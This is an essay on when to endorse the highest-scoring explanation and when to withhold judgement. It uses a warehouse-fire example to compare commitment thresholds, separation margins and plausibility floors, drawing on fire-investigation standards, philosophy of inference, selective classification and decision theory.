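# When to endorse the top-scoring explanation and when to withhold judgement: thresholds, margins and plausibility floors

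## Three tests before endorsing an explanation

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because, if true, it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Physicians reason this way from symptoms to a disease. Two nineteenth-century astronomers did so when they attributed the irregular orbit of Uranus to a planet that nobody had yet seen. Under the textbook rule, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), we start with some evidence and a list of candidate explanations, and infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true. Applied literally, the rule yields an answer almost every time, even when the winner is barely ahead or all the candidates are poor (hence the complaint that it can lead people to believe "the best of a bad lot").

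When an analyst asks a statistical model or a language model to rank explanations, one will always come top, even if none is good enough to report as the answer. The analyst can use three tests to decide whether to withhold judgement: the top explanation's score, its lead over the runner-up, and how well it fits the evidence regardless of its rivals.

Suppose a warehouse burns down overnight. An investigator gives a model the burn patterns, the alarm log, photographs of the wiring and the inventory, and asks it to rank three possible causes: arson, an electrical fault, and goods that heated themselves until they caught fire, as oily rags can. The owner was the last person in the building, and a wrong finding of arson would ruin him.

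Each of the three causes is an explanation, or hypothesis, that could account for the evidence and competes with the others on the list. Endorsing an explanation, or committing to it, means reporting it as the answer so that others may act on it. Withholding judgement, or abstaining, means reporting no single answer. The true cause may also be an unlisted explanation, such as a lightning strike or sparks from a roofer's torch.

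### Scores and tests

A score is any number the model uses to rank explanations, such as a mark out of ten or a count of votes over repeated runs. Scores are probabilities only if each lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1 over a list of explanations that exclude one another and are assumed to cover every possibility. Scores that meet these conditions can still be badly wrong. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% are true.

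The commitment threshold is the lowest score or probability at which the investigator may endorse the leading explanation. The separation margin is the lead over a rival that the investigator requires before endorsing it, expressed as a difference between scores or a ratio. Gilbert Harman, who seems to have coined the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, saw that a margin would be hard to set. *Inferring and Explaining* quotes him as saying that there is a problem about how to judge that one hypothesis is "sufficiently better" than another.

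The plausibility floor is how well an explanation must fit the evidence, regardless of its rivals, to stay in contention. Philosophers added it to the textbook rule of inferring the best explanation. Alan Musgrave required the best explanation to be satisfactory, and Peter Lipton required it to be good enough. The amended rule depends on a criterion for "good enough", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet supplied one.

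Fire investigators use a version of the last two tests without numbers. Their standard reference is NFPA 921, a guide from the US National Fire Protection Association. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for NFPA 921*, an investigator has determined the cause if exactly one hypothesis survives testing against all the data. If the investigator has rejected every hypothesis, or cannot reject two or more, the 2021 edition classifies the cause as "undetermined", as quoted in *State of New Jersey v. Ronal Ordonez-Lima* (Ostrer, 2024), a ruling on whether a jury could hear a detective's finding of arson. Rejecting every hypothesis amounts to finding nothing above the floor. The rule about two or more survivors acts as a margin and is stricter than most, since a surviving rival blocks the finding however far behind it is.

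In this example with invented figures, the threshold is 0.80 and the margin is a difference of 0.20. Fit is the share of past arson fires whose traces looked at least as unusual for arson as these do, and its floor is 0.05.

| Scores: arson / electrical fault / self-heating | Fit of arson | Threshold (0.80) | Margin (0.20) | Floor (0.05) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.40 | pass | pass (lead 0.84) | pass | endorse arson |
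| 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.35 | fail | fail (lead 0.02) | pass | withhold: near tie |
| 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.02 | pass | pass (lead 0.75) | fail | withhold: poor fit |

The second profile is a near tie, where the lead is too small to rely on given the error in the scores. If running the same model again changes each score by 0.05, a lead of 0.02 is almost no evidence of which cause is ahead.

In this table the margin never changes the result. When scores sum to one, a leader at 0.80 leaves at most 0.20 for everyone else, so it leads by at least 0.60 and always meets a required lead of 0.20. If the threshold were lowered to 0.45, only the margin would prevent a finding of arson against the owner in the second profile. The floor does change a result, since it alone prevents endorsement in the third profile.

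Some recent systems combine all three tests. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) describes one that chooses among hypotheses about a scene's geometry by comparing each with a new image taken after a chosen motion. It abstains if the largest probability is no higher than a commitment threshold, if the two largest probabilities tie, or, when its "adequacy test" is switched on, if even the best-fitting hypothesis misses the new image by more than 2 pixels. The tie rule applies only when the two probabilities are within a billionth of each other, so the threshold would have to catch a 0.48/0.46 split.

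*Analytic Abduction* (2026) proposes a similar set of levels. An explanation is "plausible" if it scores above a low floor, and "commit-worthy" if it scores above a higher threshold and no plausible competitor is a strong enough rival to block it. Because both cutoffs apply to the same score, a leader that passes the threshold has already passed the floor. The floor therefore determines which rivals count, but it could never block a leader like the one in the third profile.

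### Why scores that sum to one conceal a poor fit

The problem with the third profile comes from dividing by the total to turn raw support into probabilities. Suppose the investigator starts with no preference among the three causes, and the evidence has a probability of 0.0085 if the cause was arson, 0.0010 if it was an electrical fault and 0.0005 if the goods heated themselves. Dividing each by their total, 0.0100, gives 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. If the evidence were a hundred times more probable under every cause, the total would be 1 and the division would give the same three results. Any factor common to all the causes cancels out, so you can't tell from the final probabilities whether all three account for the evidence poorly.

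The updating formula in *Less Than Meets the Eye* has the same property:

$$p_1(H_k) \propto \exp(-\beta e_k)\,p_0(H_k)$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of hypothesis $H_k$ before the new image, $p_1$ is its probability afterwards, $e_k$ is the mismatch in pixels, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how heavily a mismatch counts. Adding 10 pixels to every mismatch multiplies each term by the same factor, $\exp(-10\beta)$, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one, so $p_1$ stays the same although every hypothesis fits worse. The adequacy test can detect this because it uses the smallest $e_k$ directly. It can only flag such a case as unexplained, and the missing explanation has to be found by other means.

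Any sufficiently detailed record of a fire is improbable under every cause, including the true one, so a low probability does not by itself show a poor fit. A floor therefore needs an outside standard, such as a tolerance in pixels or a comparison with past cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses past cases. Its method, conformal prediction, attaches each possible label to the new case in turn and computes a p-value, the share of cases at least as strange as the resulting pair. It then keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen level. The p-values need not sum to 1, so they can all be low at once. With two possible labels, the method accepts the result if exactly one label remains, and rejects it as ambiguous if both remain or as novel if neither does. The fit column in the table above gives p-values of this kind. At a level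 of 0.05, the third profile would keep no labels if the other two causes fitted no better than arson.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between ambiguity and novelty, and points out that a model which estimates only the probability of each label given the case can signal ambiguity but not novelty. Novelty there means that a case is unlike the training data, which is related to "no listed cause fits" but may not coincide with it. The limitation still applies here, because an investigator who sees only 0.85/0.10/0.05 cannot tell how well any listed cause fits. Calibration is at best a partial protection, since a model can be right in 85% of all the cases where it gives 0.85 and wrong in most of the few where no listed cause fits.

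The detective's leading explanation in the New Jersey case was, in effect, of this sort. A row-house in Trenton burned on Christmas Day 2021, and two residents died. The detective eliminated discarded cigarettes and mechanical, chemical and electrical causes, and concluded that someone had put a flame to "available combustibles" that he could not identify. An expert for the defence testified that a match or lighter will not ignite a wooden doorsill without some other fuel, and that there was no evidence of such a fuel on the porch. Ostrer barred the detective's opinion on two grounds. First, nobody had examined the wiring beside the door in a laboratory, so an electrical cause had not been ruled out. Second, the detective had reached arson by elimination and speculation, without evidence of how the fire started, a procedure that NFPA 921 calls "negative corpus" and rejects.

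### Coverage and selective risk

Holding back costs answers. The usual accounting has two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system commits. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases in which it commits. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets them out for image classifiers and the like, and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) writes them as

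$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the system commits on case $X$ and 0 if it withholds, $h(X)$ is its answer, $Y$ is the truth, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In plain words, selective risk is wrong commitments divided by all commitments.

In this invented example, a model ranked the possible causes of 100 fires, and investigators later established the true cause of each. The top-scoring cause was wrong in 2 of the 40 fires where it scored 0.90 or more, 3 of the 20 where it scored between 0.80 and 0.90, 6 of the 20 where it scored between 0.60 and 0.80, and 10 of the 20 where it scored below 0.60.

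| Threshold | Commitments (coverage) | Wrong commitments | Selective risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 (100%) | 21 | 21% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 80 (80%) | 11 | 14% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 60 (60%) | 5 | 8% | 24 |
| 0.90 | 40 (40%) | 2 | 5% | 41 |

People tend to leave out the last column. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 prevents three wrong findings but gives up seventeen right ones. Whether that is worthwhile, and so which threshold is best, depends on how harmful a wrong finding is compared with an open file.

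*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) claims only that rejecting more cases *can* lower selective risk, and sometimes it raises the risk instead. Suppose two of the errors in the example were moved, so that the band from 0.80 to 0.90 held one and the top band held four. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would then take the system from 5 errors in 60 commitments to 4 in 40, and selective risk would rise from 8% to 10%. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a paper on aggregating a language model's chains of reasoning, makes a similar point about margins. Each increase in the required margin removes some right answers and some wrong ones, and accuracy improves only if it removes a larger share of the wrong ones. An investigator can check this only against past cases whose true cause is known.

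### Forms of withholding

An investigator who withholds judgement still has to write something in the report, and the minimum is the single word "undetermined". This protects the owner from a false finding, but readers cannot tell whether the investigator looked at the evidence.

An investigator who cannot choose one explanation can still report a shortlist. North Yorkshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Investigation methodology* tells investigators to record the cause as undetermined and explain in detail any theories they cannot discount. For the near tie, this seems clearly better than reporting nothing, since arson and an electrical fault both remain plausible and self-heating is unlikely. Sometimes a shortlist also supports a broader conclusion. If the 0.48 and 0.46 had belonged to an electrical fault and self-heating, the investigator could have reported an accident at 0.94 without specifying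 the mechanism. Fire Engineering's *Fire Investigation Basics* lists "accidental" among four standard findings, with natural, incendiary and undetermined, and counts electrical fires as accidental. However, NFPA Journal (2020) reported that the committee had decided to delete the chapter on classifying causes from the 2021 edition of NFPA 921, so those categories no longer have that guide's full backing.

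A shortlist would mislead for the third profile, because listing three causes suggests that one of them is correct. It is more useful to report that none of the candidate causes fits and that new ones are needed.

A request for evidence names the observation that would separate the surviving explanations. In the Trenton case, that was a metallurgical examination of the wiring. What to ask for depends on why the scores are close, which the margin alone does not show. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes this point about its own system, which scores how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each condition of a scientific claim, then takes the difference. The difference is near zero both when there is no evidence either way and when there is strong evidence on both sides. Almost any evidence would help in the first situation, but in the second, more of the same probably will not,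 and it is better to find out which of the conflicting items is wrong.

Referral means passing the case to someone with more skill or authority. Hendrickx and colleagues list this as one advantage of models that abstain, since experts then spend their time on a small number of hard cases. That assumes the expert does better than the model on those cases, which somebody has to check.

### Acting without endorsing

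An investigator can still take precautions while withholding a finding. On the same morning, they can preserve the camera footage in case the fire was arson, have an electrician inspect the owner's other building in case the wiring caused it, and move the remaining stock apart in case the goods heated themselves. They don't have to believe any of these explanations, because each step costs little and makes sense if its explanation might be true.

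*A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) builds a formal system around this separation. In its illustration, a clinical team hedges across two competing diagnoses because committing to the wrong one would be catastrophic. The paper argues that probability alone cannot distinguish "highly likely" from "commit-worthy". That seems too strong, since ordinary decision theory distinguishes them by letting the threshold depend on how harmful an error would be. The paper's examples are still good, and they involve irreversible acts, such as destroying the only physical copy of a record before confirming that the archival copy is readable.

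Courts also separate the two questions. Ostrer barred the detective from telling a jury that the fire was arson, but he did not end the prosecution. He observed that science sometimes demands more certainty than the legal system, in which the state must prove guilt only beyond a reasonable doubt, and that other courts have let arson cases rest on circumstantial evidence alone. So in the warehouse case, the police may keep investigating the owner while the fire report reads "undetermined". Clearing the site before anyone has tested the wiring would be harder to justify, because it would destroy the evidence that could show the fire was not arson.

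## Philosophical arguments and simulations on accepting the best explanation

The textbook rule concludes that arson caused a warehouse fire because arson explains the fire better than the other listed causes do. Bas van Fraassen attacked this step in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), objecting that the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, the rule can be reliable only if our lists usually include the best explanation there is, and we have no grounds for thinking they do. If a roofer's torch started the fire and nobody listed it, comparing arson with faulty wiring more carefully will not reveal the cause.

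Davey (2023), in *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation*, puts the problem as a dilemma. If an explanation has to beat rivals that nobody has thought of, it is hard to see how anyone could justify claiming that it does. If it only has to beat the known rivals, it is hard to see why beating them gives us good reason to believe it.

One response is to add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that one entry is true. But "none of these three causes" predicts nothing about burn patterns or alarm logs, so the investigator cannot rank it as an explanation. If ranked anyway, it would probably come last even when it was true. The investigator can reserve some probability for it, but has to base that probability on other evidence, such as a record of how often past lists missed the cause.

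The better-known repair is the plausibility floor, which requires the best explanation to also be good enough. This answers only part of the objection, because a floor guards against a bad lot only when every explanation in it seems implausible. Suppose the torch started the fire and left traces that would be odd for all three listed causes. Arson then falls below the floor, and the investigator rightly withholds judgement. But if the torch left traces much like those of arson, arson clears the floor and beats its rivals even though it is false.

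In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, one of the two astronomers who had inferred an unseen planet from the orbit of Uranus, tried the same reasoning on Mercury. Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from Newton's predictions, and a planet or a group of smaller bodies nearer the Sun would have accounted for the difference. Astronomers had good reason to call this explanation satisfactory, since the same kind of explanation had led them to Neptune. But the planet did not exist, and the true explanation, general relativity, was not among the candidates until 1915.

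Theo Kuipers avoided the problem another way, by weakening the conclusion. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, he would infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. Van Fraassen's objection doesn't apply to this inference, because the premise and the conclusion are both comparative. In the warehouse case, an investigator could report that arson is the best supported of the three causes examined. That would be honest, but it is a form of withholding judgement, and an insurer would still not know whether to pay.

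### Josephson's six considerations

In 1994, John and Susan Josephson, who built diagnostic software around this kind of inference, listed what an evaluator should consider before accepting the conclusion of such an inference. Walton reproduces the list in *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments*. The right-hand columns below apply it to the three tests and the warehouse.

| Consideration | Role | In the warehouse |
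|---|---|---|
| How decisively the leader beats its rivals | separation margin | arson leads by 0.02 or by 0.84 |
| How good the leader is by itself | plausibility floor | the traces are typical, or odd, for arson |
| How reliable the data are | sets how far to trust the scores | the clock in the alarm log may be wrong |
| How thorough the search for alternatives was | bears on unlisted explanations | did anyone ask about work on the roof? |
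| Costs of being wrong, benefits of being right | stakes | a false finding ruins the owner |
| How pressing the need for a conclusion is | stakes | a laboratory could test the wiring first |

The Josephsons treated the first four items on the list as bearing on how likely the conclusion is, and the last two as practical matters. They gave no weights, cutoffs or threshold for commitment, although the stakes would presumably set that threshold.

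Strength on one consideration does not make up for weakness on another. For example, a lead of 0.84 over two rivals is weak support if nobody asked about the roof. Josephson (2001) argues in *On the Proof Dynamics of Inference to the Best Explanation* that an inference to the best explanation can go wrong in only a few ways, which is why a short checklist is feasible. Josephson calls the hypotheses under comparison a contrast set, and stresses in the essay's notes the importance of evidence that this set includes the true explanation. This is the only item on the checklist that directly addresses van Fraassen's objection, and it is the hardest to measure.

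The Josephsons' own example of everyday inference has low stakes. A driver stops at a filling station because the gauge reads nearly empty. The gauge might be broken, but the driver has no reason to think so and has not filled the tank for a long time. That is plenty of evidence for a five-minute stop. A pilot about to cross an ocean should want more evidence than a gauge reading "full", because being wrong would be far more dangerous.

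### Acceptance rules stated in probabilities

Philosophers have also tried to specify when a probability is high enough for acceptance. Their rules require mutually exclusive hypotheses, but real explanations are often compatible. For example, an electrical fault may have started the fire and oily rags may have spread it. Schupbach's *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations* points out that, under the usual statements of inference to the best explanation, we should infer exactly one candidate, even though sometimes several are true together and sometimes a near tie makes agnosticism rational. The discussion below assumes that the fire had exactly one of the three listed causes, with probabilities of 0.70 for arson, 0.15 for an electrical fault and 0.15 for self-heating.

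The simplest rule, which philosophers call the Lockean thesis, is to believe a claim if and only if its probability reaches a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the investigator may not endorse arson. But the investigator may report both that the fire was not electrical and that it was not caused by self-heating, because each of those claims has a probability of 0.85. Any reader who knows there were only three possibilities will then conclude that it was arson, even though the rule bars the investigator from endorsing that conclusion.

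This is a small version of the lottery paradox, which *Cut-off points for the rational believer* (Lissia, 2022) credits to Henry Kyburg (1961). In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, we should believe of each ticket that it will lose. If we also believe whatever follows logically from our beliefs, we must believe that no ticket will win, even though we know that one will. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction at any threshold below 1.

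With only three causes, any threshold above two thirds prevents an outright contradiction, because at least one cause has a probability of a third or more and its denial cannot pass. The milder problem remains, as the 0.70 example shows. Kyburg responded by denying that we may always join accepted claims together. For someone writing a report, it is easier to apply the threshold to all the report's claims taken together. The two denials have a joint probability of 0.70, so only one of them can go in the report.

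Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), proposed a rule that weighs the wish to avoid error against the wish for information. Suppose a report leaves open a set $K$ of the $n$ causes on the list, where cause $i$ has probability $p_i$. If every cause carries equal information, the expected value of the report is

$$V(K)=\sum_{i \in K}\left(p_i-\frac{q}{n}\right)$$

The probabilities of the causes left open add up to the chance that the true cause is among them. The investigator subtracts $q/n$ from this sum for each cause left open, because each one makes the report less informative. The number $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the investigator values information, and a higher $q$ leads to bolder conclusions. To get the highest result, the investigator rejects every cause whose probability is below $q/n$ and keeps the rest.

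With $q = 0.5$ the cutoff is 0.167. Both rivals fall below it, so the investigator endorses arson at 0.70. With $q = 0.4$ the cutoff is 0.133. No explanation falls below it, so the investigator reports "undetermined". In the lottery each ticket's probability of winning is 1/1,000, which is never below $q$/1,000, so we reject none of them. We can never reject everything on a list under this rule, because the probabilities would then sum to less than $q$, and they have to sum to 1.

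Lin and Kelly, in *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic*, favour rules that compare each hypothesis with the most probable one, the leader. In the simplest such rule, we reject a hypothesis when the leader is more than a set number of times as probable. This is a separation margin expressed as a ratio. If the required ratio is 4, the investigator endorses arson, because at 0.70 it is 4.7 times as probable as either rival. In the lottery every ratio is 1, so we reject no ticket. We never reject the leader, so a contradiction cannot arise within one list.

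The rules part company on other profiles:

| Arson / electrical / self-heating | Threshold of 0.80 on the leader | Levi's rule, $q = 0.5$ | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.15 / 0.15 | withhold | arson | arson |
| 0.80 / 0.18 / 0.02 | arson | arson or electrical | arson |
| 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.06 | withhold | arson or electrical | arson or electrical |

A ratio margin of 4, like the difference of 0.20 in the earlier example, adds almost nothing to a threshold of 0.80. An explanation that meets the threshold also meets the margin, except possibly when the split is exactly 0.80 and 0.20. But an explanation can meet the margin without meeting the threshold, as the first row shows.

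Ruling out one cause can push another past the threshold without changing its ratio to a third. Suppose a chemist rules out self-heating with a test that has no bearing on whether arson or the wiring is more likely. The probabilities become 0.82 for arson and 0.18 for an electrical fault. Arson now passes the threshold of 0.80, but it is still 4.7 times as probable as an electrical fault. The ratio measures how well the evidence separates the two causes, while the probability measures the chance that a finding of arson is wrong, which has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18.

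A ratio margin is dangerous on its own when the list of explanations is long. Suppose the investigator gives arson a probability of 0.18 and each of twenty kinds of accident a probability of 0.041. Arson is 4.4 times as probable as any rival, so a rule requiring a ratio of at least 4 permits a finding of arson that is 82% likely to be false. If the investigator had asked only whether the fire was deliberate or accidental, "accidental" would lead by 0.82 to 0.18, a ratio of 4.6, and the same rule would permit the opposite finding.

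Lin and Kelly accept that what we may endorse depends on the question, and they prove that acceptance rules become trivial if we forbid this dependence. In *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, Climenhaga raises a related problem, arguing that if we infer the best explanation at each of several levels, we can end up with inconsistent beliefs. He takes this to count against any version of inference to the best explanation that departs from ordinary probability theory. Whoever is right about belief in general, the conclusion of a fire report shouldn't depend on how someone divided up the list of explanations. A commitment threshold of 0.80 prevents that here, since it blocks arson and lets "accidental" through.

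### Beliefs and guesses below certainty

In *Belief is Weak* (2016), John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue that the standard for ordinary belief is rather low. "I believe it will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds natural, while "It will rain, but I'm not sure" sounds much odder. They conclude that we can be entitled to believe things that we are not entitled to assert.

Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, in *Good Guesses* (2022), explain how people choose what to guess. A good guess trades accuracy against informativeness, and on their account its expected value is

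$$P(A) \times J^{\,s(A)}$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability of answer $A$, $s(A)$ is the share of the possible complete answers that it rules out, and $J$, which is at least 1, expresses how much informativeness matters. Take the near tie of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06. When $J = 1$, the best answer is the whole list, which is certain to include the truth. When $J = 4$, "arson or electrical" is worth 1.49 and "arson" only 1.21. When $J = 8$, "arson" is worth 1.92 and "arson or electrical" 1.88, so the investigator should guess arson, at a probability below one half and with a lead of 0.02.

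I do not think that guess is irrational, and a detective deciding which witness to interview first has to make one like it. The account also explains why "arson or self-heating" would be a strange guess, because it skips a cause that is more probable than self-heating. But endorsing an explanation is much closer to asserting it than to guessing it. The weak-belief view is a good argument against making analysts pretend they have no opinion, but it does not justify printing that opinion as the finding. An investigator could write "undetermined" and add, under a separate label, that arson is slightly ahead, provided readers will keep the two apart.

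### The cost of error

How much evidence an assertion needs may depend on what happens if it is false. Richard Rudner gave this argument, now called the argument from inductive risk, its classic form in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison, but we would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

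Richard Jeffrey agreed in 1956 that accepting hypotheses would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. He reasoned that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be good enough for treating animals but not children, so no single verdict of "accepted" suits both. Rudner had anticipated a reply like this, arguing that to settle on a probability of 0.85 is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.85. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about that degree.

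Jeffrey's advice is useful in the warehouse case because the insurer, the prosecutor and the electrical inspector face different consequences, and each could apply a different threshold to the same probabilities. But the investigator would also need to report the fit and the extent of the search, since probabilities alone may not reveal a poor fit or a short search.

Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, raised a further problem for Jeffrey's division of labour. Scientists also make risky choices while producing the evidence. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which ones contained tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes false positives more likely, while leaving them out makes false negatives more likely. A fire investigator faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether a stain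 on the floor is a trail of petrol, long before anyone calculates a probability.

In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962), Levi took a middle position. He denied that accepting a hypothesis is the same as acting on it, and argued that statistical theory does not force us to equate the two. An inquirer can accept a hypothesis for the sake of knowing the truth, and the seriousness of a mistake need not mean its practical harm. This view suits a scientist working alone on a question. It fits less well when an analyst's report goes straight to an insurer, because endorsing an explanation then invites other people to act on it, and the analyst has to consider that a mistake could ruin the owner.

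### Simulated inference from doubtful evidence

None of these arguments measures how often a rule leads to the right answer. Computer simulations can, but only in a very simple world. The earlier ones tested rules for adjusting probabilities, such as a rule defended by Igor Douven that gives a bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such rules can be faster on average than standard Bayesian updating at raising the probability of the true hypothesis above a high threshold. Anyone who plans to accept a hypothesis at that threshold would also want to know how often a false one reaches it first.

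Dellsén and Trpin, in *Testing Abductions From Uncertain Evidence*, simulated outright acceptance. They were interested in what to infer when some of the evidence may be wrong. Imagine hearing a thud outside and finding the rubbish bins knocked over. A raccoon seems the best explanation. But you may also have heard a car door just before, and that would point to a person. They compared three rules:

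- Under Basic inference to the best explanation, you treat all the evidence alike, doubtful or not, and infer that a person did it.
- Under the Filtered rule, you throw out the doubtful evidence and infer that it was a raccoon.
- Under the Evidentially Robust rule, you find the best explanation for every combination of doubtful items, included or left out, and infer only what all the winners have in common. Here that is merely that some animal did it, as opposed to the wind.

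In the simulation, the explanations were possible biases of a coin. The computer tossed a coin and gave the simulated reasoner a report of each toss and a degree of confidence in it. A report with 70% confidence was correct 70% of the time. The reasoner then used a confidence cutoff to sort the reports into certain and uncertain, and picked the bias closest to the observed share of heads.

Dellsén and Trpin illustrate this with a two-headed coin. The reasoner knows only that the coin is two-headed, two-tailed or fair, and registers seven of ten tosses as heads and three, wrongly, as tails. All five reports above the cutoff of 0.8 are heads. The Basic rule gives the false answer "fair", the Filtered rule gives the true answer "two-headed", and the Robust rule gives "two-headed or fair", which is true but less informative.

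The scoring therefore gave a false conclusion a fixed penalty $p$ and a true one a reward of $(k/m) \times r$, where $m$ is the number of false hypotheses on the list, $k$ is how many of them the conclusion ruled out, and $r$ is the full reward. With $r = p = 1$, the three rules in the example score −1, 1 and 0.5.

The full study varied the number of tosses (10, 25, 50 or 100), the number of possible biases (3, 7 or 11), the certainty cutoff (from 0.5 to 0.9) and the rewards and penalties. That made 780 combinations. Running each combination with every possible true bias took 5,460 simulations of 1,000 rounds each.

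In the baseline setting of ten tosses, seven biases and equal reward and penalty, the Robust rule had the best average score. Its advantage was clearest when reasoners treated reports with confidence between 0.5 and 0.8 as uncertain. More tosses improved the average score for every rule. They also made the Basic rule's scores more variable, but made the Robust rule's scores steadier when the certainty cutoff was strict. The Filtered rule's scores were erratic with ten tosses and a cutoff of 0.9 because filtering sometimes left hardly any evidence.

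Which rule performed best depended on the task. With only three possible biases, the Basic and Filtered rules did well and often beat the Robust rule. With seven or eleven, Dellsén and Trpin report that the Robust rule consistently performed best, at least with a strict cutoff, although they describe the relevant plot with the words "There is no obvious best rule". Bolder rules did as well as the Robust rule or better when errors carried no penalty, but the Robust rule did much better when the penalty was high and the task was hard. Dellsén and Trpin conclude that there may be no single correct rule for all situations.

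Much of this pattern follows from the scoring. When the list has three hypotheses, naming two of them forfeits half the reward. With seven hypotheses it forfeits a sixth, and with eleven only a tenth. Suppose the leading hypothesis has probability $a$, the runner-up has probability $c$, and there are $n$ hypotheses in all. With equal reward and penalty, naming the leader alone earns $2a-1$ on average, and naming both earns

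$$(a+c)\,\frac{2n-3}{n-1}-1$$

Naming the leader alone is better only if $a/c$ is greater than $2n-3$. The scoring therefore amounts to a ratio margin, which is 3 with three hypotheses, 11 with seven and 19 with eleven. Because this margin rises, hedging would have looked better on longer lists even if neighbouring biases were no harder to tell apart there.

The extreme settings are even less informative. In the "high risk" example, a wrong answer lost 10 points and a right one earned nothing, so a reasoner who always named every bias on the list would have scored zero, the best possible result. In the "low risk" example, a wrong answer had no penalty, so a reasoner who knew which hypothesis was likelier would have had no reason to hedge. These results confirm that caution helps when only errors count, but they don't show how much caution is right in the cases between, where most analysts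 work.

The simulated reasoners also had help that real ones lack. Their confidence in each report was calibrated, so they knew which evidence to doubt and by how much. The true bias was always on the list, so van Fraassen's problem could not arise. Dellsén and Trpin also judged an explanation only by how closely its bias matched the observed share of heads, leaving out simplicity, scope and other disputed criteria. They equate this with choosing the hypothesis that makes the evidence most probable, but the two can differ. Nine heads and one tail match a two-headed coin more closely than a fair one, but the fair coin makes that result more probable because a two-headed coin cannot land tails.

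The Robust rule is still a useful check for someone ranking explanations with a model. If the clock in the alarm log may be wrong, the investigator can rank the explanations with the log and again without it. If arson ranks first with the log and an electrical fault ranks first without it, the finding depends on an untested clock. Each further doubtful item doubles the number of rankings, so ten items would require 1,024. Dellsén and Trpin recommend the method only as far as a reasoner can keep track of the combinations.

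The Robust rule cannot replace a separation margin, however, because it responds to doubtful evidence but not to a small lead. Suppose there are seven possible biases and the reasoner is certain of all ten reports, six heads and four tails. All three rules then pick a bias of 2/3, because there is no doubtful evidence to filter or leave out. Yet the evidence is only 1.11 times as probable under that bias as under a fair coin. A rule with even a modest margin would return "2/3 or fair", but the study did not include one. Dellsén and Trpin suggest testing a reasoner who assigns probabilities to all the possible conclusions and picks the one with the highest expected accuracy. This would be a fairer comparison for the Robust rule than either of the two rules it was tested against.

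## What decision theory says about thresholds, margins and floors

According to decision theory, a reasoner who can assign a probability to each explanation and a loss to each mistake should choose the report with the lowest expected loss, counting "undetermined" as a possible report. This rule directly gives a commitment threshold. It gives a separation margin only in special circumstances, and a plausibility floor only if the true explanation may be missing from the list.

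### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the simplest case, for pattern-recognition systems. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$. If the leading explanation has probability $p$, committing to it has an expected cost of $1-p$, while abstaining always costs $c$. Committing is therefore cheaper exactly when

$$1-p < c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1-c$$

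If a false finding about the warehouse is five times as bad as leaving the file open, then $c$ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.80. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. The rule does not use the runner-up's probability.

In *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) point out that a system choosing among $n$ explanations never abstains if the penalty for abstaining, $c$, is higher than $1-1/n$. This is because the leading explanation always has a probability of at least $1/n$. With three explanations the limit is 0.67, which is the average loss from a blind guess.

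The cost of abstaining can also differ from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as $c(x)$ for this reason. If a laboratory can test the wiring next week, leaving the file open until then costs little, and the investigator should set a high threshold. If the fire destroyed the wiring, waiting achieves less and the threshold should be lower. (Sequential tests calculate this cost from the price of further evidence.)

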